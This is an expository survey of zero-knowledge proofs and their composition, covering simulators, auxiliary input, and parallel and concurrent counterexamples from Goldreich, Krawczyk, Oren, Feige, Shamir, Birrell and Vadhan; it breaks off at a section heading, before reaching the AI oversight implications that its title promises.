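# Zero-knowledge proofs run in parallel and concurrently: which guarantees fail, and what this means for AI oversight

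## What an interactive proof promises and what a simulator shows (1985–1986)

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond its truth. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), and it has since become a basic tool of cryptography. Alice can use such a proof to identify herself to Bob by showing that she knows the secret behind her public record, and Bob learns nothing that he could later use to pose as her. Participants in a larger protocol can use it to show one another that they are following the rules without revealing their private data.

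The 1985 definition concerns one prover and one verifier who talk once. Rosen (2003), in *The Round-Complexity of Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, points out that the internet makes it more realistic to assume many simultaneous conversations, where an attacker who controls many of the parties can use one conversation to attack another. A protocol that is secure in a single conversation may not be secure in this setting. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, their notes of a lecture by Goldwasser, apply the same model to machine learning, with the company that trains a model as the prover and the client who receives it as the verifier.

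### Interactive proofs

The usual model of a proof that is easy to check is the class NP. A type of statement belongs to NP if every true statement of that type has a short string, called a witness, that lets an efficient algorithm confirm it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For the claim that a graph has a tour visiting every vertex exactly once, the tour itself is a witness. Anyone who checks the claim this way learns the tour as well as the fact that one exists.

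Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff likened NP proofs to those that can be "written down in a book" and proposed a model for proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listeners may ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power and an efficient verifier who can toss coins exchange messages about a statement that both can read, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions:

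- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability very close to 1.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier almost always rejects, whatever the prover does.

The soundness error is the highest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted. The formal definition requires this error to be negligible, meaning that for sufficiently long statements it falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of their length. A single run of a simple protocol usually has a much larger error, so the parties repeat the protocol.

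Interactive proofs get most of their power from the verifier's random choices. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (presented in 1986, published in full in 1991), gives a proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, sends the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin toss, and the prover is right half the time. With m such questions, the soundness error is 2^−m. Nobody knew of a short witness for this kind of claim, so interaction and randomness seemed to make it possible to prove claims that have no short written proof.

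An interactive proof is sound no matter how much computing power the prover has, whereas an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, typically because cheating would require breaking a cryptographic scheme. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau studied arguments at about the same time but at first called them interactive proofs too, and Goldreich and colleagues complain that this caused confusion.

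The class BPP, which will also come up repeatedly, contains the problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve with a small probability of error and without help from a prover.

### The three-colouring protocol

A graph is three-colourable if each vertex can have one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph is three-colourable is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient procedure translates any statement in NP into a claim that some graph is three-colourable. Goldreich and colleagues chose this problem because a protocol for it works for every statement in NP. Their prover needs no unusual computing power, only a valid colouring as its witness.

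They first describe the protocol with locked boxes. One session goes as follows.

1. The prover permutes the three colours at random (there are six ways to do it), puts the resulting colour of each vertex in a box marked with that vertex's number, locks the boxes and sends them without the keys.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random and names it.
3. The prover sends the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge. The verifier opens them and accepts if they hold two different colours out of the three.

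That makes three rounds, where a round is one message from either party. The digital version replaces each box with a commitment, a message that fixes a value without revealing it. The prover encrypts the colour together with a fresh random string and sends the result. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the colour and the string, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that the two results match. Each encrypted message has only one decryption, so the prover cannot change a colour after hearing which edge the verifier wants. Such commitments exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

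Suppose the graph has 100 edges and is not three-colourable. However the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge is faulty, meaning that its boxes hold two equal colours or something that is not a colour. The verifier picks a faulty edge with probability at least 1/100, so the soundness error of one session is at most 0.99. Repetition lowers the error because the verifier chooses a new edge at random each time and rejects if any session fails. For a graph with m edges, k sessions run one after another have an error of at most (1 − 1/m)^k. With m = 100, that is about 0.37 after 100 sessions and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² sessions, which is 10,000 for this graph and brings the error below e^−100.

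Each session reveals to an honest verifier only two different random colours, which it could have picked itself. The prover must permute the colours afresh in step 1, because if it kept the same colours in every session, the verifier could ask about one edge after another and reconstruct the whole colouring.

But a dishonest verifier can choose its edge any way it likes, for instance by computing it from the commitments it has just received. Such deviations can matter a great deal. In the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, an honest verifier learns only the result of its own coin toss, but a dishonest one can send a third graph that interests it and learn from the answer which of the two graphs it matches. Goldreich and colleagues remark that intuition should not be trusted about every possible deviation, and so a definition and a proof are needed.

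### Zero-knowledge and the simulator

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their definition with a reporter who is thinking of calling a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could sit at home and type out conversations just like the ones he would have with the officer, then she gives him no knowledge about the crime, however long she talks.

In the formal version, an algorithm called the simulator produces the typed conversation. The verifier's view of a session consists of the messages it receives and its own coin tosses. A protocol is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier V\*, honest or not, there is an efficient simulator that takes only the statement as input and, whenever the statement is true, produces an output that looks like V\*'s view of a real session with the prover. V\* could then have worked out anything it can work out after the session by running the simulator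 beforehand.

The view includes the verifier's coin tosses because the verifier can combine them with the messages to learn more than the messages alone reveal. Let n be the product of two large primes. Suppose the verifier picks a random x and sends x² mod n, and the prover replies with a random square root y of that number. Anyone can fake these two messages by choosing y first and squaring it. But the verifier also knows x from its coin tosses, and half the time x and y together yield a prime factor of n.

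"Looks like" can have three strengths, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper, set side by side:

- Perfect zero-knowledge: the simulated view and the real one have exactly the same probability distribution.
- Statistical zero-knowledge: the two distributions may differ, but the sum over all possible views v of |Pr[real view = v] − Pr[simulated view = v]| is negligible, so that even an observer with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart.
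- Computational zero-knowledge: the distributions may be far apart, but no efficient test gives noticeably different results on them.

The 1989 version also gives the verifier an auxiliary input, a string representing any information it already has when the session begins, such as a record of earlier sessions.

For one session of the three-colouring protocol the simulator works like this. It does not have a colouring, and it does not need one.

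1. Pick an edge (u, v) at random. Commit to two different random colours at u and v, and to the dummy value 0 at every other vertex.
2. Give these commitments to V\* and see which edge it names.
3. If V\* names (u, v), open the two commitments, write down the session and stop. If it names any other edge, rewind V\*: put it back to where it stood before the commitments arrived, and start again from step 1 with new random choices.

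How long this takes depends on how often V\* names the edge that the simulator picked. If the commitments revealed nothing about their contents, V\* would choose independently of the simulator and name the same edge once in m tries on average. Real commitments hide their contents only from efficient algorithms, but V\* is efficient, so if it avoided the prepared edge noticeably more often than chance, it could be used to break the encryption. Goldreich and colleagues use this argument to prove that each try succeeds with probability at least 1/(2m). With 100 edges, the simulator therefore needs about 100 tries on average, and provably no more than 200 on average.

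The simulator's running time is polynomial only on average, since an unlucky run could take a very long time. For this protocol, the simple fix is to have the simulator give up after m² tries. With 100 edges, the chance that all 10,000 tries fail is extremely small.

A simulator can produce an accepting session without a colouring because it can rewind the verifier. If the verifier names an edge the simulator cannot answer, the simulator returns the verifier to its state before it received the boxes and sends new ones. A cheating prover cannot do this to a real verifier. The record of a session convinces nobody else, since anyone could have written it with the simulator.

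The result is only computational zero-knowledge, because an observer with unlimited computing power could open the dummy commitments and find the zeros. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results of the late 1980s showing that no NP-complete problem has a perfect or even statistical zero-knowledge proof unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapses. Most complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely. This limit does not apply to arguments, and Brassard and his co-authors showed that every statement in NP has a perfect zero-knowledge argument if factoring large numbers is hard. A protocol designer for NP can therefore choose between soundness that holds against unlimited provers and secrecy that holds against unlimited verifiers.

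The running time of the simulator also varies from protocol to protocol. To prove that two graphs *are* isomorphic, the prover sends a shuffled copy, and the verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and asks for the relabelling that turns it into the copy. The simulator has to guess only that one toss, so it needs two tries on average, and its output has exactly the same distribution as a real conversation. Goldreich and colleagues call the ratio of the simulator's running time to the verifier's the tightness of the protocol, and they regard it as the most important measure of efficiency. It is a constant for graph isomorphism and m for three-colouring.

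### Black-box simulators and public coins

The three-colouring simulator uses the same procedure for every verifier V\*. It sends V\* messages, reads the replies and sometimes goes back a step, without examining V\*'s program. Such a simulator is called black-box. The original definition also allows a different simulator for each verifier, which could in principle use that verifier's program. Goldreich and Krawczyk observed in the 1990s, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, that every zero-knowledge protocol then known had a black-box simulator, and they found it hard to imagine how anyone could exploit this extra freedom.

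A protocol is public-coin if the honest verifier's messages are just the results of its coin tosses, so that it hides nothing from the prover. A cheating verifier may still send anything. Three-colouring is public-coin because the verifier only announces a random edge. The test for non-isomorphic graphs is not, because it would be worthless if the prover could see the coin. László Babai independently devised the public-coin model under the name of Arthur–Merlin games, and Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that the two models can prove exactly the same statements. Goldwasser and colleagues conjectured in 1989 that public coins are less powerful when the proof must also be zero-knowledge.

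### Two sessions at once

In each of two sessions, A and B, of a three-round protocol, the prover sends messages 1 and 3, and the verifier sends message 2.

| Composition | Order of messages |
|---|---|
| Sequential | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
| Parallel | A1 with B1, then A2 with B2, then A3 with B3 |
| Concurrent (one possibility) | A1, B1, B2, B3, A2, A3 |

In sequential composition one session ends before the next begins. In parallel composition the sessions move in lockstep, and the verifier has the opening messages of both before it answers either. In concurrent composition the attacker decides the order. The order in the table lets a dishonest verifier hold session A open, go through the whole of session B, and only then choose its question in A. Six messages that must keep their order within each session can be interleaved in 20 ways, and the number grows very fast as sessions are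 added. The honest prover gets no help from coordination either: Rosen takes it as unrealistic that provers would consult one another, so each session runs as if it were the only one. (In older papers the words can mislead. Goldreich and Krawczyk write "concurrently" for sessions in lockstep.)

Sometimes there are many sessions because there are many people to convince. Alice identifies herself repeatedly, and to more than one party. In the larger protocols that Goldreich and colleagues had in mind, participants prove at each step that their messages are correct, and several may do so at the same time.

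The other reason is soundness. One three-colouring session with a soundness error of 0.99 gives very little assurance, so the parties have to run many. If they run them sequentially, the simulator still works, because V\*'s question in one session can depend only on what has already happened. The simulator can finish a session, keep it and move on to the next. For 1,000 sessions on the graph with 100 edges, it needs about 100,000 tries in all.

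Running the 1,000 sessions one after another, however, would require the parties to exchange 3,000 messages, each of which adds a delay over a network. In parallel, the same sessions take three rounds. Goldreich and colleagues could not prove that the parallel version leaks no more than the sequential one, even for their simpler protocol for graph isomorphism, because a simulator that must match all of the verifier's choices at once almost never succeeds.

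## Protocols that are safe once and leak when run twice (1986–1994)

If a verifier learns nothing from one session of a protocol, one would expect it to learn nothing from two. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, compare this to adding zeros, which always gives zero. Cryptographers wanted the expectation to hold because a designer building a large protocol from smaller ones may use the same zero-knowledge proof hundreds of times, and would like to establish the proof's secrecy only once.

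Soon after the 1985 definition appeared, several researchers noticed that it covers only a verifier that begins a session with nothing but the statement. A verifier beginning its second session also has everything it received in the first. Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir proposed a protocol that they suspected would leak when run twice. In 1990, Goldreich and Krawczyk used this idea to prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that such protocols exist. D. Simon had independently found another example in a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, but it works only if secure encryption exists.

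### A leak in two sequential sessions

Their protocol uses a set of strings that works like a list of passwords. For every length n there is a set S_n of strings of 4n bits, with two properties:

- It is pseudorandom: no efficient test can tell a random member of S_n from a random string of 4n bits.
- It is evasive: an efficient algorithm that receives any n-bit string as input has only a negligible chance of producing a member of S_n.

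So anyone who receives a password cannot tell it from noise, and others cannot make one up. Goldreich and Krawczyk had already shown that such sets exist and that an algorithm can list S_n, though far too slowly for the verifier to use. A prover with unlimited computing power can run it to check whether any given string is on the list.

The protocol also needs a secret. Let K be a function that assigns a bit, 0 or 1, to every string x and that no efficient randomised algorithm can compute. One session on an n-bit statement x goes as follows.

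1. The verifier sends a random string s of 4n bits.
2. The prover checks whether s is in S_n. If it is, the prover replies with K(x). If it is not, the prover replies with a random member s₀ of S_n.

The verifier accepts in either case, which is safe because Goldreich and Krawczyk count every string as a true statement, so there is nothing to prove. The protocol is artificial, but they point out that a designer could modify a zero-knowledge proof of any other kind of statement in the same way, with the same result.

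The simulator for one session only has to produce the prover's reply. An efficient verifier has a negligible chance of sending a member of S_n, so the simulator can ignore the case in which the prover reveals K(x). It always replies with a random string of 4n bits, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the random member of S_n that the real prover would send.

A dishonest verifier can follow the rules in the first session and receive s₀, then send s₀ instead of a random string in the second. The prover finds s₀ in the set and replies with K(x). Because the set depends only on the length of the statement, the verifier can reuse s₀ in later sessions to get K(x′) for any other n-bit statement x′. No efficient simulator can imitate this attack. The last message in a real pair of sessions is always K(x), so an accurate simulator would have to output K(x) almost every time, but no efficient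 algorithm computes K.

The 1985 definition requires that what the verifier sees be useless for any efficient computation. The string s₀ meets this requirement because it looks random to the verifier. But the verifier can send it back to the prover, who has unlimited computing power and recognises it as a password.

### Auxiliary input

Goldreich and Oren's remedy is to give the verifier an auxiliary input. An interactive proof is auxiliary-input zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier V\* there is an efficient simulator M such that, for every true statement x and every string y, the output of M on x and y is indistinguishable from V\*'s view of a session on x with auxiliary input y. The string y can even be one that no efficient algorithm could have found. M receives the same y, so the definition concerns only what the session adds to what the verifier already had. The honest verifier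 does not use an auxiliary input. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, Martin Tompa and Heather Woll, and Feige and Shamir independently arrived at similar remedies.

The password protocol fails the new definition in a single session. Let y be a member of S_n. V\* sends y, the prover replies with K(x), and the simulator has to produce K(x) from x and y. Since y looks random to every efficient algorithm, the simulator would also succeed with a random string in place of y, so it could compute K(x) from x alone.

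Goldreich and Oren proved that every protocol with a black-box simulator satisfies the stricter definition. The protocols in use all had such simulators, so the definition excluded none of them. In the proof, they take a verifier V\* with auxiliary input y and write y into V\*'s program. This produces a verifier with no auxiliary input, which the black-box simulator can handle like any other. They did not know whether every auxiliary-input zero-knowledge protocol has a black-box simulator.

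### The sequential composition theorem

With this definition, the sum-of-zeros expectation can be proved. If k protocols are auxiliary-input zero-knowledge, and a prover and a verifier run them one after another on statements x₁, …, x_k, then the whole sequence is also auxiliary-input zero-knowledge.

To prove this, Goldreich and Oren turn any verifier V\* that attacks the whole sequence into a verifier V′ that attacks one session. The auxiliary input of V′ contains V\*'s original auxiliary input, its coin tosses and every message it has received. V′ uses these to restore V\* to the state it had reached, then runs it for one more session. Each of the k protocols is auxiliary-input zero-knowledge, so each has a simulator for V′. The simulator for the sequence runs these k simulators in order.

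1. Choose V\*'s coin tosses r and write down a starting record h₀, which contains the statements, the auxiliary input y and r, but no messages.
2. Run the simulator for the first protocol with h₀ as the auxiliary input. Its output is a new record h₁, which includes a simulated first session.
3. Run the simulator for the second protocol with h₁ as the auxiliary input, and so on up to h_k.
4. Output the coin tosses and all the messages in h_k.

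Each simulated session may differ slightly from a real one, and the next simulator starts from this slightly wrong record. Goldreich and Oren show that the errors cannot build up by much. Let H_i be the record of a sequence in which the first i sessions are real and the other k − i are simulated. Then H₀ is entirely simulated and H_k is entirely real. For any efficient test T that outputs 0 or 1,

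|Pr[T(H_k) = 1] − Pr[T(H₀) = 1]| ≤ Σ |Pr[T(H_i) = 1] − Pr[T(H_{i−1}) = 1]|,

where the sum runs over i from 1 to k. If the left side equals δ, at least one term on the right is at least δ/k. With 1,000 sessions and δ = 0.01, for instance, some neighbouring pair differs by at least 0.00001.

H_i and H_{i−1} differ only in session i, which is real in one and simulated in the other. Both probabilities are averages over the possible records of the i − 1 real sessions that came before, so some record h\* gives a difference of at least δ/k. With h\* as the auxiliary input for session i, an efficient algorithm can take a view of that session, simulate the sessions that follow, and apply T to the result. This algorithm distinguishes a real session i from a simulated one with an advantage of at least δ/k. But the simulator for session i is accurate for every auxiliary input, including h\*, so δ/k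 must be negligible, and so must δ.

The order of real and simulated sessions in H_i matters because a real session may require a prover with unlimited computing power, which an efficient test cannot run. The real sessions come first and enter the argument only as the fixed string h\*, which nobody has to compute. The sessions after session i are simulated, so they are efficient. The 1985 definition does not allow this use of h\*, because h\* may contain something like a password.

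The proof covers a fixed number k of protocols, but in practice the number often grows with the size of the statement, as it does for three-colouring. Goldreich and Oren note that the theorem still holds in this case if all the sessions use protocols from a fixed finite list, because a failure at any point in the sequence would then be a failure of one of finitely many simulators.

### Two rounds are not enough

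Goldreich and Oren also showed that a two-round proof can be auxiliary-input zero-knowledge only for problems in BPP, which the verifier can solve without a prover. In a two-round protocol, the verifier tosses coins r, computes a question α from the input x and r, and sends α to the prover. The prover sends back an answer β, and the verifier checks β against r. The protocol for non-isomorphic graphs has this form, with the shuffled copy as α and the prover's choice of graph as β.

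Consider a dishonest verifier that simply sends whatever string it has as its auxiliary input. If the protocol is auxiliary-input zero-knowledge, this verifier has a simulator M, and anyone can use M to decide whether x is true:

1. Toss coins r and compute the question α as the honest verifier would.
2. Run M on x with α as the auxiliary input, and take the prover's answer β from its output.
3. Accept x if the honest verifier with coins r would accept β.

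If x is true, M's answers are as good as the real prover's. The real prover cannot tell that the question came from a dishonest verifier, so it answers correctly, and the algorithm accepts. If x is false, M has α but not r, just like a cheating prover. If M often found an acceptable answer, a cheating prover could run M and break soundness. The algorithm is efficient and almost always right, so the problem is in BPP. For computational zero-knowledge, the proof needs a slightly stronger kind of indistinguishability that allows the test extra information, because the test here needs r.

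For graphs, such a simulator would give an efficient test of whether two graphs are isomorphic, and nobody had found such a test. Protocol designers dealt with this by having the verifier first prove that it already knew the answer to its own question, which added rounds to the protocol.

This proof does not carry over to the 1985 definition. William Aiello and Johan Håstad had constructed a two-round protocol that is zero-knowledge in the 1985 sense for a problem outside BPP, in a setting where all parties can consult an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. Goldreich and Oren's argument also holds when there is an oracle, so if it applied to the 1985 definition, it would contradict this result.

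They also showed that a protocol in which the prover tosses no coins can be auxiliary-input zero-knowledge only for problems in BPP, so the three-colouring protocol needs its random permutation of colours or something like it. A zero-knowledge protocol that never accepts a false statement, they found, exists only for problems in RP, a subclass of BPP, even under the 1985 definition. Zero-knowledge protocols for problems outside RP must therefore have some soundness error, which repetition can make very small but cannot eliminate. Goldreich and Krawczyk extended the two-round bound to three rounds for protocols with black-box simulators and negligible soundness error.

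### A leak in two parallel sessions

Adding auxiliary input to the definition of zero-knowledge fixed sequential composition but not parallel composition. Goldreich and Krawczyk constructed two protocols that are each zero-knowledge under the strictest definitions, including the black-box one, but whose parallel composition is not zero-knowledge even in the weak sense of 1985. Many researchers had believed that the parallel versions of the basic protocols, including the one for NP, were zero-knowledge. Goldreich and Krawczyk thank Silvio Micali for being one of the few who strongly objected.

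A single list of passwords is no longer enough, because the verifier's auxiliary input could contain one of them. Goldreich and Krawczyk therefore use 2^n lists for each n. These are sets S_1, S_2, …, S_{2^n}, each containing 2^n strings of 4n bits. Each set is pseudorandom, and together they are evasive in a stronger sense. Even an algorithm given a polynomial amount of information in advance has only a negligible chance of producing a member of S_i if it learns the random index i afterwards. The advance information can include passwords for some of the lists, but there are far too many lists for it to be likely to cover a random one.

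They prove by counting that such a collection exists. There are at most 2^(2^(n/2)) circuits of size 2^(n/4). For each circuit, the probability that a randomly drawn collection contains too many sets that the circuit can hit is at most e^(−2^(n/2)). The product of these two bounds is less than 1, so at least one collection resists all the circuits.

The two protocols use the same collection and the same secret function K. In the challenge protocol, the prover names a list and reveals K(x) to a verifier that can present a password from that list. In the handout protocol, the prover gives the verifier a password from any list the verifier names. Both protocols have five steps, some of them empty to keep the two aligned.

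| Step | Challenge protocol | Handout protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prover sends a random index i | – |
| 2 | – | The verifier sends a random index j |
| 3 | – | The prover sends a random member r of S_j |
| 4 | The verifier sends a random string s of 4n bits | – |
| 5 | The prover sends K(x) if s is in S_i, and an empty message otherwise | – |

Each protocol is easy to simulate on its own. For the challenge protocol, the simulator picks a random i in step 1 and always sends an empty message in step 5. This is almost always right, because even a verifier with an auxiliary input has a negligible chance of sending a string in S_i. For the handout protocol, the simulator answers the verifier's index with a random string of 4n bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from a member of S_j.

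When the two protocols run in parallel, a dishonest verifier can do the following.

1. It receives the index i in the challenge session.
2. It sends the same index in the handout session, so that j = i.
3. It receives a random member r of S_i in the handout session.
4. It sends r in the challenge session, where it should have sent a random string.
5. The prover finds that r is in S_i and sends K(x).

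The verifier now has a bit that it could not have computed, and no efficient simulator can produce it.

Auxiliary input does not help here because it covers only what the verifier has when a session begins. This verifier needs a member of S_i between steps 1 and 4 of the challenge session, and it gets one from step 3 of the other session. The attack would fail if the two sessions ran one after the other, as the sequential composition theorem guarantees. If the handout session came first, the verifier would have to name an index before the prover had chosen i, and the two would match with probability 2^−n. If the challenge session came first, the verifier would have to send s before it could ask for a member of S_i.

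The proof of the sequential theorem also fails for the parallel run. Suppose we try to simulate the parallel run by running the two simulators side by side. In step 3 the verifier gets a random string instead of a password, and in step 4 it passes this string to the challenge session. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the string from a password, but the real prover in the challenge session can, because it can check membership in S_i. The sequential proof works because only efficient algorithms receive simulated messages, whereas in the parallel run a simulated message from one session may reach a prover with unlimited computing power in the other.

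Goldreich and Krawczyk merge the two protocols into one that can fail when run in parallel with itself. The verifier first tells the prover which of the two to run. A single session of the merged protocol is zero-knowledge, but in two parallel sessions the verifier can choose the challenge protocol in one and the handout protocol in the other, and then carry out the attack.

Because of the counterexample, nobody can prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge just by showing that it consists of zero-knowledge protocols run in parallel. The counterexample does not show that the parallel three-colouring protocol leaks anything, since the prover there has no passwords to hand out. Goldreich and Krawczyk did not think that the failure counted against the definition of zero-knowledge. They regarded sequential composition as a fundamental requirement and parallel composition as a way to save rounds.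 They compared parallel composition to interleaving the symbols of two expressions that each equal zero, which need not produce another expression equal to zero. They suggested settling for a weaker guarantee in parallel, such as witness indistinguishability.

### Provers with limited computing power

Both counterexamples depend on a prover with unlimited computing power, because it must recognise members of a set that no efficient algorithm can recognise. In most cryptographic applications, the prover is an ordinary computer that holds a witness. The counterexamples also apply only to computational zero-knowledge, because their simulators replace a member of a very sparse set with a random string, which an observer with unlimited computing power would notice. In the 1990s, Goldreich and Krawczyk knew of no sequential counterexample with an efficient prover, and none for perfect or statistical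 zero-knowledge.

Birrell and Vadhan (2009), in *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*, found that limiting the prover matters in the sequential case. If the prover is efficient, a protocol that is zero-knowledge in the 1985 sense, without auxiliary input, remains so for any fixed number of sequential sessions on the same statement. For two sessions, the proof starts with a simulator for V\*'s first session. Birrell and Vadhan build a new verifier that privately runs this simulator to produce a made-up first session, then enters a real session and behaves as V\* would after the made-up one. The new verifier starts with only the statement, so the 1985 definition guarantees a simulator for it, whose output covers both sessions.

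It remains to show that V\* gets the same results from the prover after a simulated first session as after a real one. If the results differed, an efficient test given the witness could play the prover in the second session and tell from the outcome whether the first was real, which would contradict the accuracy of the first session's simulator. This argument fails if the prover has unlimited computing power. In the password protocol, the prover responds differently to a real password than to a random string, and no efficient test can reproduce its response.

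The argument works for three or more sessions, but each new simulator is for a verifier that contains the previous simulator, so the running time can grow with every layer. If each layer squared the running time, ten layers would turn n steps into n^1024. Goldreich and Oren's theorem avoids this growth because its simulators are all for the same verifier V′ and run one after another, so their running times add up. Birrell and Vadhan left open whether the 1985 definition is enough for efficient provers when the number of sessions grows with the length of the statement.

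Their positive result also depends on giving extra information to the tests that compare simulated views with real ones. The usual definition allows this, and the information can include the witness. Birrell and Vadhan show that if the tests receive only the statement, two sequential sessions can leak again, provided that some problem in NP lies outside BPP. Their protocol is a version of the password protocol with an efficient prover. The prover holds two strings a and b of 4n bits each. A string z of 4n bits is a password if the first 5n/4 bits of a·z + b are all zero, with arithmetic in the finite field with 2^(4n) elements. Someone with a and b can easily check a password or generate a random one. For suitable a and b, an efficient algorithm with at most n bits of prepared information can do neither. This limit covers the verifier, which has only the n-bit statement x.

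The prover also has a secret w, which it reveals to anyone who sends a password. Birrell and Vadhan let x describe a logical circuit and let w be an input that makes the circuit output 1. A dishonest verifier can obtain w in two sessions. An efficient simulator would have to find such inputs by itself, which would solve an NP-complete problem. They conclude from their two results that zero-knowledge under the 1985 definition is preserved over a fixed number of sequential sessions if and only if the tests are at least as powerful as the prover. They still recommend auxiliary input for most purposes, because their positive result does not cover sessions on different statements or combinations with other protocols.

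An efficient prover offers no such protection in the parallel case. *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (Feige and Shamir, 1990) gives a protocol with an efficient prover that is perfectly zero-knowledge in one session but reveals the prover's whole witness in two parallel sessions. The protocol relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent w for which g^w leaves remainder x when divided by p, given a large prime p and numbers g and x. With p = 23, g = 5 and x = 8, the answer is w = 6, because 5⁶ = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient method for ordinary computers.

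Feige and Shamir start from an ordinary zero-knowledge proof of knowledge for this problem. In a proof of knowledge, the prover shows that it knows a witness, not just that one exists. Formally, an efficient algorithm called an extractor must be able to obtain a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier, by running that prover repeatedly. The new protocol has these steps.

1. The verifier tries to guess w. It sends 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, which is what almost always happens.
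2. If the verifier sent 0, the prover shows that it knows w with the ordinary proof.
3. If the verifier sent 1, the roles are reversed and the verifier uses the ordinary proof to show the prover that it knows w. If the prover is convinced, it sends w to the verifier. If not, it stops.

In a single session, the prover reveals w only to a verifier that has just shown it already knows w. In that case, a simulator can get w by running the extractor on the verifier, so the session leaks nothing.

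With two parallel sessions, a dishonest verifier sends 0 to one prover and 1 to the other. The prover that received 0 proves that it knows w. The verifier relays messages in both directions between the two provers, so the prover that received 1 is convinced by this proof and sends w to the verifier, which knew nothing about the secret beforehand. A simulator cannot use the extractor here, because the verifier has no witness to extract and takes all its answers from the other session.

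The protocol works because x has only one witness. If there were several, the prover's last message would reveal which one it was using, so even a single session would leak. Feige and Shamir point out that the construction works for any problem that has a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge and exactly one witness for each true statement. Birrell and Vadhan restate this as a more general assumption, that one-way functions exist and that some problem in UP (the class of NP problems with at most one witness per statement) lies outside BPP.

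Birrell and Vadhan obtained the same failure from a different assumption, that secure key agreement exists. In a key agreement protocol, two parties exchange messages in public and end up with a shared key that an eavesdropper cannot distinguish from random bits. The statement in their zero-knowledge protocol is a transcript of such an exchange, and either party's coin tosses serve as a witness. A genuine transcript therefore has at least two witnesses, but all of them lead to the same key. The prover ends by sending this key, where Feige and Shamir's prover sends its witness, so a single session does not show which witness the prover has. As before, the dishonest verifier relays the proof from one session to the other and receives the key. Birrell and Vadhan also require that someone who knows one party's coin tosses can check whether a transcript is genuine. Many existing schemes satisfy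 this, including the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

Their simulator for a single session has to find a witness whenever the verifier's proof succeeds, without taking too long on average. Suppose the verifier succeeds with probability p and witnesses are m bits long. The extractor needs about q/(p − 2^−m) steps, where q is a polynomial in the length of the statement. The simulator runs it only with probability p, so if p is greater than 2 × 2^−m, the expected number of steps is at most p × q/(p/2) = 2q. If p is smaller, the simulator can try all 2^m possible witnesses, which takes at most p × 2^m ≤ 2 tries on average. The simulator does not know p, so it runs both searches at once and stops when one succeeds.

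In a February 2010 revision, Birrell and Vadhan replaced both assumptions with the single, more general assumption that some NP problem has witnesses with a secret feature. This feature is the same for all witnesses of a statement and easy to compute from any one of them, but hard to compute from the statement alone. In Feige and Shamir's protocol the feature is the witness itself, and in the key agreement protocol it is the key. In 2009, Birrell and Vadhan had left open whether the existence of one-way functions alone would be enough to produce such a failure.

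## Why three rounds are too few for zero-knowledge (1990–2018)

Designers wanted to run many copies of the three-colouring protocol in parallel, which lowers the soundness error without adding rounds, but they did not know whether the parallel version was still zero-knowledge.

The obvious simulator extends the one for a single session. It guesses an edge in each copy, prepares all the boxes accordingly and succeeds only if V\* names exactly those edges. It cannot keep the copies it guessed correctly and redo only the others, because V\* sees all the boxes before it names any edge. V\* may compute every edge from all the boxes, so new boxes in one copy can change its choice in every other. With 100 edges and k copies, the simulator therefore needs about 100^k tries.

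| Copies | Soundness error | Simulator's tries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^2,000 |

Ten copies still give almost no assurance, and the simulator is already impractical. The graph isomorphism protocol does better because the verifier's challenge is a single coin toss. With 20 copies, the soundness error is about one in a million and the simulator needs about a million tries. But the simulator's work still grows as fast as the error shrinks, so the simulator is no longer efficient once the error is negligible.

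### The two theorems

A cleverer simulator might have avoided the guessing. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved in 1990 that no black-box simulator can, unless the problem is so easy that nobody needs a prover. Their two theorems rest on no unproven assumption:

- A problem has a three-round interactive proof that is zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator if and only if it is in BPP.
- A problem has a public-coin interactive proof with a constant number of rounds that is zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator if and only if it is in BPP.

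A constant number of rounds does not grow with the length of the statement. The "if" direction is trivial because the verifier can decide a problem in BPP without a prover. Both theorems require a negligible soundness error and also hold for arguments.

The parallel three-colouring protocol, with enough copies to make the error negligible, falls under both. A black-box simulator for it would put three-colouring, and therefore all of NP, in BPP, which very few complexity theorists believe is possible.

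### Running the simulator without a verifier

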